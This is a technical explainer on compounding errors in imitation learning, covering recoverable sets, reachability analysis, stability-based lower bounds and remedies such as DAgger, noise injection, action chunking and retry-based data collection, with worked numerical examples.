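The boundary is the strongest push divided by the growth rate, $1/0.25=4$. A motor twice as strong would move it to 8.

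If a learner pushes in the right direction but too weakly, with $a=-0.2x$, the error grows by 5% per step instead of 25% and takes 76 steps to pass 4. An expert who takes over after 50 steps, when $x$ is 1.15, needs two steps to bring the system back to zero. After 75 steps, with $x$ at 3.88, the expert needs 16. After 76 steps, with $x$ at 4.08, the expert can't bring it back at all. So the error compounds but stays recoverable for 75 steps, and the 76th action is an irrecoverable mistake. That action was the strongest correction the learner had made, a push of 0.78, but keeping $x$ below 4 required at least 0.86.

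The number of steps the best policy needs gives little warning of the boundary:

| Starting error | Fewest steps back to zero |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 3.9 | 17 |
| 3.99 | 27 |
| 3.999 | 38 |
| 4 or more | No return |

Below the recovery limit of 4, an error ten times closer to the limit takes only about ten more steps to correct. If each step away from zero adds a penalty of 1 and 1,000 steps remain, an error of 3.9 leads to a total penalty of 17, and an error of 4.1 leads to 1,000. A developer who tracked only the penalty for errors that were corrected would see it rise slowly until the error was almost at the limit.

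### Computing the recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which some allowed sequence of actions avoids failure for good. Control theorists call it the viability kernel, a term that *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) credits to Aubin (1991). If the small system breaks when $|x|$ exceeds 10, a short backward calculation finds the set:

1. Start with every state that hasn't failed, $|x|\le10$.
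2. Remove the states from which no allowed action leads back into the set. A state survives if $1.25|x|-1\le10$, which means $|x|\le8.8$.
3. Repeat with the smaller set. A bound of $c$ becomes $0.8(c+1)$, so 8.8 becomes 7.84, then 7.07.

After $k$ rounds the bound is $4+6\times0.8^k$, which converges to 4. It would also converge to 4 if the system broke at 1,000. (If it broke at 3, the recoverable set would be $|x|\le3$, since the motor can hold the system there.)

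*Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) explains that the set after $k$ rounds contains the states that some controller can keep within the limits for at least $k$ steps. An error of 4.5 stays in the set for 11 rounds and drops out in the twelfth. A developer who stopped after ten rounds, or tested recovery for only ten steps, would mistakenly class it as safe.

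*On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022) calls this the outside-in method, because it approaches the true set from outside. The inside-out method starts from a small set where a controller can certainly keep the system, and each round adds the states that can reach the current set. From $|x|\le1$, the bound grows to 1.6, then 2.08, and reaches 3.68 after ten rounds. Stopping early excludes some recoverable states but never includes an irrecoverable one, which is the better error when a mistake may be impossible to undo.

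### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Real systems move continuously and are subject to disturbances the controller doesn't choose, such as wind. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability extends the backward calculation to such systems. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game between two players. One chooses the control and tries to avoid the failure set, while the other chooses the disturbance and tries to force the system into it. In the paper's example, the failure set contains every position in which two aircraft are within five miles of each other horizontally. The controller flies one aircraft and treats the other as the opponent.

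The calculation finds the states from which the opponent can win within a given time, whatever the controller does. The standard name for these states is the backward reachable tube (*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, 2026). When the calculation covers unlimited time, the states outside the tube are the recoverable set, as *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) states for systems with disturbances.

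The opponent may respond to the control at each instant. Wind doesn't do this, but a guarantee has to cover every possible wind, including the one that happens to be worst for the chosen control. If a gust can shift $x$ by up to 0.2 at each step of the small system, the useful part of the strongest push falls from 1 to 0.8, and the boundary moves from 4 to $0.8/0.25=3.2$. A gust as strong as the motor would leave no recoverable state, because it could push the system away from zero and then cancel every correction.

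To turn a yes-or-no question into something a computer can solve, the method records how far the system stays from failure. Without gusts, the margin in the small system is $10-|x|$, and the best margin that a controller can maintain for $k$ steps is

$$V_k(x)=\min\Big\{10-|x|,\;\max_a V_{k-1}(1.25x+a)\Big\},\qquad V_0(x)=10-|x|$$

A negative margin means failure is unavoidable within $k$ steps. For a starting error of 4.5, the margin is 0.18 over 11 steps and −1.28 over 12. In continuous time, this recursion becomes a partial differential equation whose solution also gives the best control in each state.

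Solving that equation usually means storing a value at every point of a grid. With 100 points per variable, one variable needs 100 values. A drone described by its position and velocity in three dimensions has six variables and needs a trillion values. Bansal and colleagues review ways to split some systems into smaller problems, but *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still says that the classical method works only for systems with few variables because the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables.

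### Inevitable collision states

Roboticists have a version of this idea called an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot takes, given how the robot and the obstacles move. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h that is two metres from a large wall and can no longer avoid hitting it.

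A point mass that can brake with a deceleration of at most 1 needs a distance of at least $v^2/2$ to stop from speed $v$. At zero speed, only positions inside the obstacle are doomed. As speed rises, the doomed region extends further in front of the obstacle. A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared cannot stop before hitting a wall straight ahead if the wall is within about 12 metres at 50 km/h, or 48 metres at 100 km/h. On the mountain road, the last point at which the driver can avoid the edge therefore depends on the car's speed as well as its position.

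The region of inevitable collision becomes hard to work out when the obstacles are more complicated. LaValle describes a small aircraft that flies into a cave with a network of corridors, where it may have no way to avoid a collision. In that case, the region includes the cave and every state outside it from which the aircraft can't avoid entering. A car that can't reverse out of a dead-end alley is trapped, but it isn't in an inevitable collision state because it can stop and stay there forever. If the car had a destination to reach and was penalized for arriving late, the same position would count as irrecoverable.

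LaValle notes that sampling-based planners don't compute the region of inevitable collision because it is too complicated. Researchers have since made progress in restricted settings. In *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014) used reachability to enlarge obstacles in the space of positions and velocities, which avoids testing a sample of possible controls. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations either exclude too many safe states or fail to guarantee safety. Its algorithm guarantees safety for unlimited time only in two special cases, because a general guarantee isn't possible when obstacles move.

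### Incremental stability

The recoverable set describes what the best controller could do. To predict how a learner's small errors spread, control theorists ask whether nearby trajectories converge. A system is incrementally stable if two runs that start in different states, and receive slightly different actions, end up close together once the actions agree again. The exponential version, for states $x,x'$ and actions $a,a'$, requires constants $C\ge1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that

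$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^t\|x_1-x'_1\|+C\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{t-k}\|a_k-a'_k\|$$

The effect of an old difference shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ at each step. For example, $x_{t+1}=0.8x_t+a_t$ satisfies this condition with $C=1$ and $\rho=0.8$. If two runs start in the same state and their actions differ by 0.01 at every step, their states never differ by more than $0.01/(1-0.8)=0.05$.

The condition can apply to the system alone (open-loop stability) or to the system with a controller attached (closed-loop stability). The system with growth of 1.25 is unstable alone. The controller $a=-1.25x$ returns it to zero in one step if $|x|$ is at most 0.8, the range in which the motor can supply the push. No controller can stabilise the system once $|x|$ exceeds 4, so closed-loop stability can hold only inside the recoverable set.

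*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes incremental stability as the counterpart of recoverability for continuous control. A stable expert can recover from any bounded push. The paper also points out that open-loop stability is common in robotics. Many policies output a target position for a robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there. The system that the policy controls includes this low-level controller, which keeps it stable.

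### Exponential error without a cliff

It would be natural to expect that behaviour cloning is safe in a stable system with a stable expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that it isn't. Their main theorem assumes the following:

- The system is deterministic and smooth, and exponentially stable both alone and with the expert in control.
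- The expert is deterministic and smooth, and chooses its action from the current state.
- The learner has $n$ recorded runs and no further access to the expert or the system, whose dynamics it doesn't know.
- The learned policy also looks only at the current state. Its average action varies smoothly, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state.

Let $\epsilon_n$ be the rate at which the best achievable error on the expert's states falls as $n$ grows, with errors added over the run. There are problems that meet these conditions in which the learner's imitation gap is at least of order

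$$\min\Big\{1.05^T\epsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}$$

where $L$ limits how steeply the policy's average action can change with the state, and $M$ limits how sharply that slope can change. Before the cap applies, the factor $1.05^T$ is about 11 for 50 steps, 131 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. The result covers every way of learning from the recordings, including methods that know the cost function.

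The quadratic bound for discrete actions gives no useful guarantee in continuous control because it depends on how often the learner's action differs at all from the expert's. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which the learner's typical error shrinks to about $1/n$ after $n$ samples, but its actions never exactly match the expert's. The disagreement rate is therefore 1, and the bound is vacuous.

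### Two systems that look the same

The proof rests on two systems whose recordings are identical but which need opposite corrections. Each has two state variables, $p$ and $q$, and an action for each. With the construction's one free parameter set to 0.2, they are:

| | Next $p$ | Next $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | $1.2p+0.3q+a_p$ | $-0.3p+0.6q+a_q$ |
| System 2 | $-0.95p+0.3q+a_p$ | $0.6q+a_q$ |

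Both systems return to zero if left alone. In System 1, this depends on how the variables affect each other, because a positive $p$ pushes $q$ down and a negative $q$ then pulls $p$ back.

The demonstrations start with $p=0$. In both systems the expert applies $a_p=-0.3q$, which cancels the effect of $q$ on $p$ and keeps $p$ at zero. In both, $q$ shrinks by 40% per step, so nobody could tell from the recordings which system produced them.

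In System 1, however, cancelling that link removes what kept $p$ under control, so the expert has to correct $p$ itself and would add $-1.2p$ to its action. In System 2, it would add $+0.95p$. Neither correction appears in the data, because $p$ is always zero.

A learner that copies the recorded actions and varies smoothly must behave near zero like $a_p=-0.3q+kp$, for some number $k$ that the data don't determine. At each step $p$ is then multiplied by $1.2+k$ in System 1 and by $-0.95+k$ in System 2. It shrinks in System 1 only if $k$ is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in System 2 only if $k$ is between −0.05 and 1.95. No value satisfies both. The best compromise, $k=-0.125$, makes $p$ grow by 7.5% per step in either system, so an error of 0.01 passes 1 after 64 steps. (The theorem uses a more cautious 5%.)

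Errors compound only once $p$ moves away from zero, and a learner could keep it there by copying these linear rules exactly. The full construction therefore starts half of the runs in a separate region, where the right action follows a complicated curve that no finite set of recordings fully determines. The expert's first action in that region brings $p$ to exactly zero, where it stays, while the learner's first action leaves $p$ small but nonzero, and its errors compound from there.

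The system can recover from every state. The right expert could return $p$ to zero in a single step, and the system would settle by itself even if the controller were switched off. The theory also places no limit on the size of an action, so there is no boundary like the one at 4. The whole loss comes from the learner having copied only half of a correction.

In simulations of a system of this kind, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a behaviour-cloned policy performed worse when run as training continued, even though its error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up, and over time random actions outperformed every learned policy tested. This confirms that the copied feedback caused the learned policies' errors to grow.

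### Policies that escape the construction

Simchowitz and colleagues show that dropping any one of the restrictions on the learned policy defeats this construction. They explain this with a simpler system, $x_{t+1}=\pm\rho x_t+a_t$, in which $\rho>1$ is known but the sign isn't. Take $\rho=1.25$ and a starting error of 0.1. A smooth policy that looks only at $x$ can't work for both signs, but several others can:

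- A policy with memory can compare the state before and after one action, work out the sign and apply the right correction from then on.
- A policy that alternates between $-1.25x$ and $+1.25x$ is right on one of its first two steps. At worst the error grows to 0.25 before it disappears.
- A deterministic policy without memory can switch between the two corrections depending on the size of $x$. It has to switch ever more often near zero, so it isn't smooth.
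- A policy can toss a coin at each step to choose between the two corrections. The chance that an error remains after $t$ steps is $2^{-t}$, but a surviving error has grown to $0.1\times2.5^t$.

If the cost of a step can't exceed 1, the coin-tossing policy's expected cost per step never rises above about 0.16, because large errors become rare faster than their cost grows. But the policy depends on being able to take actions of any size. If actions can't exceed 1 in size, five wrong guesses in a row take the error from 0.1 to 4.69, which is beyond the point of no return, and this happens in one run in 32. A strategy that limits compounding errors can therefore cause irrecoverable mistakes in a system with a point of no return.

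Policies that predict several actions at once, or that can choose between quite different actions in the same state, are already common in robotics. Researchers usually justify the second kind by saying that human demonstrators solve a task in several ways. The coin-tossing example suggests that such policies could help even when the expert always does the same thing. The evidence for this is still preliminary. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that many smooth random policies suffer some amplification, though mostly through rare, large errors.

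No choice of policy helps if the system is unstable without the expert's control. For such systems, another theorem in the same paper gives a gap of order $\min\{2^T\epsilon_n,1\}$ for every learner that has only the recordings, even one with memory and unrestricted randomness. To do better, the learner needs different data or knowledge of the dynamics. The theorem requires the number of state variables to grow, though slowly, with the horizon. The proof needs at least 43 variables for 100 steps, so it doesn't apply to the system with one variable.

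### When errors stay bounded

Simchowitz and colleagues also give conditions under which behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth. If the system is exponentially stable with the *learner* in control, and the cost changes no faster than the state and action do, then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\frac{C(2+L)}{1-\rho}\,E$$

where $E$ is the learner's expected total action error on the expert's states. With $C=1$, $\rho=0.8$ and $L=1$, the factor is 15. An average action error of 0.001 over 1,000 steps gives $E=1$ and limits the gap to 15, and doubling the horizon doubles the limit. The catch is that the expert's stability doesn't imply the learner's, as the two systems show. A learner that knew the dynamics could consider only policies that stabilise them, and so avoid the problem.

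Broader data can replace that knowledge. Another of their results applies when the expert stabilises the system and its states are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying along a thin line. Behaviour cloning with a smooth policy then has a gap that grows polynomially with the horizon, provided its error on the recordings is small enough. In the example with two systems, even small variations in $p$ would have shown which correction the expert used. Zhang and colleagues build on both ideas, with guarantees for action chunking in systems that are stable on their own and for noise injection in systems that aren't. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) also assumes a stable expert, and uses that stability to bound the largest distance between the learner's path and the expert's.

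Labels on the states the learner itself reaches can also supply the missing information. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) studies a controller that must stabilize a plasma, a gas of charged particles, using only partial observations. Behaviour cloning can amplify errors exponentially in this system because the expert's run doesn't show how to act once the plasma moves in an unstable direction. The errors grow at most polynomially over long horizons if the controller's error is small on the states it reaches itself, which is what DAgger aims for, and its control field varies smoothly in space.

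### Error growth in simulated robot tasks

All of these guarantees use a single $\rho$ for the whole system. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, a preprint by an independent researcher, tested whether that is realistic by nudging one action in a simulation and replaying the rest unchanged. The nudge was about as large as a trained policy's usual error. A state counted as stable if the resulting deviation shrank at a rate that would at least halve it over 24 steps, and as unstable if it grew at a rate that would at least double it. These are the results for states from the demonstrations:

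| Task | Stable | Unstable | Neither, or unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lifting a block | 0.0% | 21.1% | 78.9% |
| Hanging a tool | 1.4% | 31.3% | 67.4% |
| Making coffee | 5.5% | 18.4% | 76.1% |
| Opening a cabinet | 1.2% | 3.2% | 95.6% |

Both the strong stability that the theory assumes and steady exponential growth are rare in these tasks. Over only eight steps, 69.7% of the block-lifting states were unstable, meaning that errors at least doubled in that time. The share is this high because short measurements mostly capture the growth before it levels off.

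When the deviation levelled off, it generally didn't shrink afterwards, so levelling off doesn't count as recovery. A robot hand that remains two centimetres off course might still lift a block but fail to hang a tool on a hook. Letting the policy observe the new state and choose again after every step often stopped the clear growth but rarely made the deviation shrink. Each test introduced only one error, while a learned policy makes a new one at almost every step, so the measurements don't show how those errors add up.

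## Remedies for compounding errors

A developer can reduce compounding errors by teaching the learner to recover from them, or by changing how the learner acts so that small errors shrink over time. Some remedies need more of the expert's time, while others make better use of existing recordings. Remedies also differ in who makes the errors during training, which matters a great deal when an error could be irrecoverable.

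### DAgger's guarantee

The bound $uT\epsilon$ depends on the learner's error rate on the states it visits, so training needs to make that rate small. But training on the states a policy visits produces a new policy, which visits different states. Ross and colleagues address this problem with a result from online learning, the study of repeated decisions in which each loss becomes known only after the decision. An algorithm's average regret is its average loss minus that of the best single choice in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

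The argument is simplest if the learner makes all the decisions after the first round.

1. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy that runs in round $i$, and let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error of any policy $\pi$ on the states that $\pi_i$ visits. Then $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the error of $\pi_i$ on its own states, which is what the bound needs.
2. DAgger trains each new policy on the data from all earlier rounds. This is a no-regret algorithm if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The average regret after $N$ rounds, $\gamma_N$, then falls roughly as $1/N$.
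3. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average error of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ rounds. By the definition of regret,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\le\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$$

4. At least one of the $N$ policies does no worse than their average. Its imitation gap is therefore at most $uT(\epsilon_N+\gamma_N)$. After about $uT$ rounds, ignoring logarithms, the regret adds only a constant, and the gap is at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus that constant.

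Suppose the policies in four rounds make errors in 20%, 8%, 3% and 1% of the states they visit, and a single policy could have fitted the labels from all four rounds with an error of 1%. The average error is 8%, so the average regret is 7 percentage points. If the error in later rounds stays at 1%, the average regret falls to 0.7 points after 40 rounds in total.

The guarantee is weak when $\epsilon_N$ is large. This happens when no available policy fits the labels from every round, and more rounds won't help. The theorem also requires more rounds when mistakes are harder to recover from. For a run of 1,000 steps, it requires roughly 5,000 rounds if $u=5$ and a million if $u=1{,}000$, though far fewer have been enough in practice. The theorem is also hard to apply to neural networks, because their loss is generally not convex in their weights.

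### Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros.

In 2011, Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a person as the expert. A linear controller received the game image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and set the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled states. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. An earlier method that picks at random among several policies still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

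The track floats in space, but the game puts the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall. A fall therefore does little harm, and the learner could fall as often as necessary while learning to drive.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the game exactly. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's policies eventually learned to free Mario by jumping.

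After 20 rounds of 5,000 labels each, DAgger's policy travelled an average distance of 2,980 on Mario stages about 4,250 long. When the expert made some of the decisions during data collection, with its share halving each round, the average was 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that this helped because the expert got Mario unstuck, which produced more varied data. Distance is measured until Mario dies, runs out of time or finishes, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from falls into gaps, which end the run, and how much from getting stuck.

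On the word-reading task, where an error does no lasting harm, training with DAgger gave 85.5% character accuracy, compared with 83.6% when training on correct previous letters.

### Noise while the expert demonstrates

If an expert driver never leaves the lane centre, the demonstrations contain no examples of how to return to it. Noise injection provides these examples by disturbing the expert's actions during the demonstration. When the driver turns the wheel, a computer adds a small random push, and the driver then corrects the car's course. The recording keeps the action the driver chose, without the push.

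In the system from the previous section, $x_{t+1}=1.25x_t+a_t$, an expert that holds $x$ at zero produces recordings in which every state and action is zero. These recordings are consistent with any correction for nonzero $x$. If a push moves $x$ to 0.1, the expert responds with $-0.125$, and a learner limited to linear rules can infer that the correction is $-1.25x$.

The noise should resemble the errors the learner will make. DART, which Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, estimates those errors from the learner itself. In the notation that Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, use to describe it, DART measures the average outer product of the learner's action errors,

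$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}$$

and then rescales it to the total error that the developer expects from the final policy. For a robot with two joints, suppose the learner's squared errors average 0.03 for one joint and 0.01 for the other, and the developer expects a total of 0.08 per step. DART then uses noise with variances of 0.06 and 0.02. The expert has to demonstrate under this noise, and a poor guess for the total may mean repeating the process.

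Zhang and colleagues show that much simpler noise can be enough in theory. They add noise of the same size in every direction to half of the demonstrations, collect all the data at once and never run the learner during data collection. They measure the squared distance between the learner's path and the expert's, with the contribution of each step capped at 1. If $E$ is the learner's squared error on this mixed data and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, the total is at most of order

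$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,E$$

Including demonstrations recorded with added noise in the training data makes error grow in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially, even if the system is unstable on its own. Undisturbed recordings alone are not enough for such systems. The result requires that the expert can stabilise the system, that the dynamics and policies are smooth, and that the noise stays below a limit set by that smoothness.

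Adding equal noise in every direction works because the system amplifies noise in the same directions in which it amplifies errors. The data therefore contain more corrections where errors grow strongly. There is less data where errors fade, but less is needed there.

The undisturbed half of the data is also useful because, in a nonlinear system, noise shifts the average path away from the one the expert would normally take. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner with only disturbed runs can have an error of order $\sigma^4$, even when one undisturbed run would remove the ambiguity. With both kinds of data, a developer can use larger noise.

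In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose six actions range from −1 to 1, adding noise of about 0.4 to each of the expert's actions improved the learner when the recordings kept the actions the expert intended. Recording the noisy actions instead was catastrophic for the learner. With enough noise, this single round of data collection did about as well as DAgger and DART. Querying the expert repeatedly may therefore be unnecessary for tasks like this one, though the expert here was a trained policy, which does not tire when its actions are perturbed.

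### Noise added after the demonstration

People find it hard to control a robot that keeps disturbing their movements, so Wang and Kantor add the noise to the recordings afterwards. Their method starts with HG-DAgger, a DAgger variant in which the expert decides when to take over from the learner and when to hand back control. A program then shifts the recorded states slightly and generates a short, smooth movement from each shifted state back to the expert's path.

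The noise is chosen by estimating the policy's errors. Comparing the policy's predicted movements with the expert's along the recorded path gives the relative size of the errors in each joint. To find their overall size, the policy is run in a simulator while being pulled towards the expert's path by varying amounts. How far it strays under each pull is used to estimate how far it would stray with no pull.

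They tested the method on a simulated three-link arm that had to reach a goal among obstacles. A planning program served as the expert and intervened when the arm was close to a collision or had stalled. Behaviour cloning from 500 demonstrations succeeded 68.0% of the time. The table gives average success rates over 100 scenes after further rounds of data collection, with noise measured in typical joint movements per step.

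| Noise added to the expert's corrections | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (HG-DAgger) | 79.9% | 87.3% |
| Fixed at 2 | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| Fixed at 4 | 82.7% | 89.2% |
| Fixed at 8 | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| Fixed at 16 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Estimated from the policy | 82.0% | 89.3% |

Most of the improvement over cloning came from the expert's corrections. Noise of the right size added about two more points by round 5, but large noise did harm once the policy had become more accurate. Estimating the noise level worked about as well as using the best fixed level, so its main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to try several.

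In a more realistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, corrections alone didn't help. Cloning succeeded 58.0% of the time and HG-DAgger 58.1% after two rounds. Most failures were collisions in the first second, which left little time for the expert to intervene. With estimated noise, the success rate was 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, but the standard errors were between 4 and 5 percentage points.

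The method assumes that a simple movement can bring the arm back from each shifted state. This assumption usually holds in open space, but in a narrow passage, the shifted state might already touch an obstacle, or the smooth path back might pass through one.

### Action chunking and stability

Action chunking, in which a policy chooses several actions at once and executes them before observing again, needs no extra data. Observing less often gives the policy fewer chances to correct its errors, but also fewer chances to react wrongly to them.

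The system $x_{t+1}=0.8x_t+a_t$ settles by itself when $a_t=0$, but a learner that has picked up the harmful reaction $a=0.3x$ makes the error grow by 10% per step if it observes the state at every step. If the learner instead predicts a chunk of $k$ actions from one observation, wrongly expecting $x$ to shrink by 20% per step under its own control, the actions are $0.3x$, $0.24x$, $0.192x$ and so on. They fade out, which gives the system time to settle before the next observation. After the chunk, the original error has been multiplied by $0.8^k(1+0.375k)$.

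| Actions per chunk | Error multiplied by, per chunk | An error of 0.01 after 100 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.10 | 138 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.00001 |

The harmful reaction is the same in every row. Only the time between looks differs.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the system is exponentially stable on its own, that the policies' actions don't change too sharply with the state, and that the predicted actions would produce stable behaviour under the learner's implicit model of the dynamics, which need not be accurate. If the chunks are long enough, the squared distance between the learner's path and the expert's is at most a constant times the learner's error on the recordings, whatever the horizon. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system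 and the policy. The policy must also execute the whole chunk, because predicting ten actions and using only the first does not give the same protection.

Acting for several steps without observing the state is dangerous when the system is unstable. In the system where deviations grow by 25% per step, a disturbance of 0.01 just after an observation grows to 0.09 after ten steps without another one. After 27 such steps, it exceeds 4, the point beyond which the learner cannot recover.

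Zhang and colleagues trained policies for a simulated tool-hanging task on 100 runs of an expert whose choices depended only on the visible state. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved success. On HalfCheetah, which has no low-level controller to hold it steady, chunking made performance much worse.

The tool-hanging result is harder to interpret than the HalfCheetah one. Zeng and colleagues have doubts about its data and expert, and very few tool-hanging states were clearly stable in the previous section's perturbation tests. Chunking evidently helped, but this may not be because the task met the theorem's stability condition.

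### Reweighting recordings with a simulator

If the expert sometimes drifts off course and returns, the recordings already contain examples of recovery, though perhaps only a few. ALICE, a family of algorithms by Spencer and colleagues, gives these examples more weight. It needs a simulator but no further help from the expert.

The simplest version runs the learner in the simulator and estimates how often the learner visits each recorded state relative to the expert. It weights each state's loss by that ratio and trains again. The new policy visits different states, so the process repeats, adding each round's weighted losses to those from earlier rounds, much as DAgger accumulates labels.

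Suppose the expert spends 1% of its time near the edge of the lane and the learner spends 10% of its time there. A limited model can either get every edge state wrong and every central state right, or get every edge state right and 2% of central states wrong. These are the resulting error rates:

| Policy | Ordinary weighting | Weighted by the learner's visits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong at the edge | 1.0% | 10.0% |
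| Sometimes wrong in the centre | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Behaviour cloning prefers the policy that can't find its way back. Reweighting prefers the one that can.

Reweighting the expert's recordings only works if the expert visits the states that the learner reaches. If the expert never goes near the edge of a cliff, there are no recordings from there to give more weight to. A careful expert never reaches the foot of the cliff either, so for a learner that might fall, the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's is infinite there. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover that learner.

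Errors in the estimated ratio also matter more when mistakes are hard to undo. With a weighted error of $\epsilon$ and an average ratio error of $\gamma$, the imitation gap is at most $uT(\epsilon+\gamma)$, where $u$ is larger when mistakes are harder to undo. For $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.01$, this bound is 5.5 when $u=5$ and 110 when $u=100$. The second value exceeds the largest possible loss in a run.

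Spencer and colleagues did not test ALICE because behaviour cloning left little room for improvement on the standard benchmarks. They did find some sign of the feedback that ALICE is meant to correct. On Walker2d, giving the cloned policy its previous action as an extra input lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, though the scores varied widely.

### Looking up similar demonstrations

*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) presents DARP, a method that keeps the demonstrations available while the robot acts and uses neither a simulator nor new data. At each step, DARP finds the recorded states most similar to the robot's current state. For each one, a network receives the recorded state, the expert's action there and the difference between the two states, and proposes an action. In the basic version, the robot carries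 out the average of the proposals.

Suppose a car is 30 centimetres right of the lane centre, but the recordings only cover positions within 10 centimetres of it. The car is then 20 centimetres from the nearest recorded position, and the recordings contain pairs of positions that far apart, on opposite sides of the centre. The network can learn from those pairs how the steering changes with position and apply the same change to the new position. Averaging over several neighbours also makes the policy less likely to act erratically between recorded states.

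On a real robot that had to screw a leg onto a table, DARP succeeded in 92% of 50 trials, compared with 44% for behaviour cloning. In six simulated manipulation tasks with 100 trials each, it raised the success rate by 15 to 31 percentage points.

Pfeifer and colleagues also examined six pairs of simulated runs in which cloning failed and DARP succeeded. Where the runs diverged, the state was less likely than 99% of the training states, while the differences from its neighbours were within the normal range. This fits the explanation that DARP performs better in slightly unfamiliar states. But they chose these pairs because DARP had succeeded, so the pairs can't show how much of the overall gain comes from this effect.

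DARP assumes that the correct action changes just outside the recordings much as it does within them. It can't supply a correction that the recordings contain no information about. In the previous section's pair of systems, all recorded states have the same $p$, so retrieving more of them wouldn't show which correction was right.

### Going back before trying again

In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a human operator takes over when failure looks imminent, first returns the robot to a familiar earlier position, and then completes the current part of the task. The run ends there, because anything later would start from a state that the person and the policy had reached together. The policy then trains on both the return and the completion by ordinary imitation.

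Returning to an earlier state undoes some progress, but it is often easier to learn than the task itself. A robot learning to hang up a shirt can start with the shirt lying on a table in many different positions, while only a few positions count as properly on the hanger. The robot can therefore put the shirt back imprecisely and still try again. If the operator instead showed how to rescue a half-hung shirt, the robot would have to learn a precise movement from an unfamiliar position.

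Ordinary data contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. Hu and colleagues found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. They also report that specialised policies trained on more than 5,000 demonstrations succeed only about 75% of the time at putting one T-shirt on a hanger.

They tested RaC on a real robot with two arms, which hung shirts, sealed airtight lids and packed takeaway boxes, and on a simulated assembly task. It outperformed the previous best methods with a tenth of the data and collection time. It also did better than collecting more full demonstrations, or corrections without the return. Success rose in proportion to the number of recovery movements that the policy made. (The tenfold saving is partly a comparison with earlier work on similar tasks, so differences between the robots may have contributed.)

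Retrying works well only if a failed attempt leaves the task intact. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, and some of the failures break something or drop it out of reach. If the robot always recovers from the other failures, its chance of eventually succeeding is:

| Attempts that end irrecoverably | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | No limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 60% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
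| 10% | 60% | 83% | 86% | 86% |
| 30% | 60% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

In the last row, attempts after the third add almost nothing. To exceed 67%, a developer would have to make each attempt safer, since teaching the robot to recover more reliably would have no effect.

### The price of practice near a cliff

Each of these methods teaches the learner to recover from mistakes, makes better use of recoveries in the recordings, or lets a stable system settle by itself. None can reduce the loss after an irrecoverable mistake. They can prevent some of those mistakes by stopping a drift before recovery becomes impossible, but the training itself may take the learner to that point.

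Suppose a team uses basic DAgger on a mountain road, with 20 runs in each round. The first policy goes over the edge in 30% of its runs, and each round halves that rate. Over ten rounds, the learner falls about 12 times. In Super Tux Kart, each fall means putting the kart back on the track, but with real cars, the team would have about 12 wrecks while the policy learned to avoid falling.

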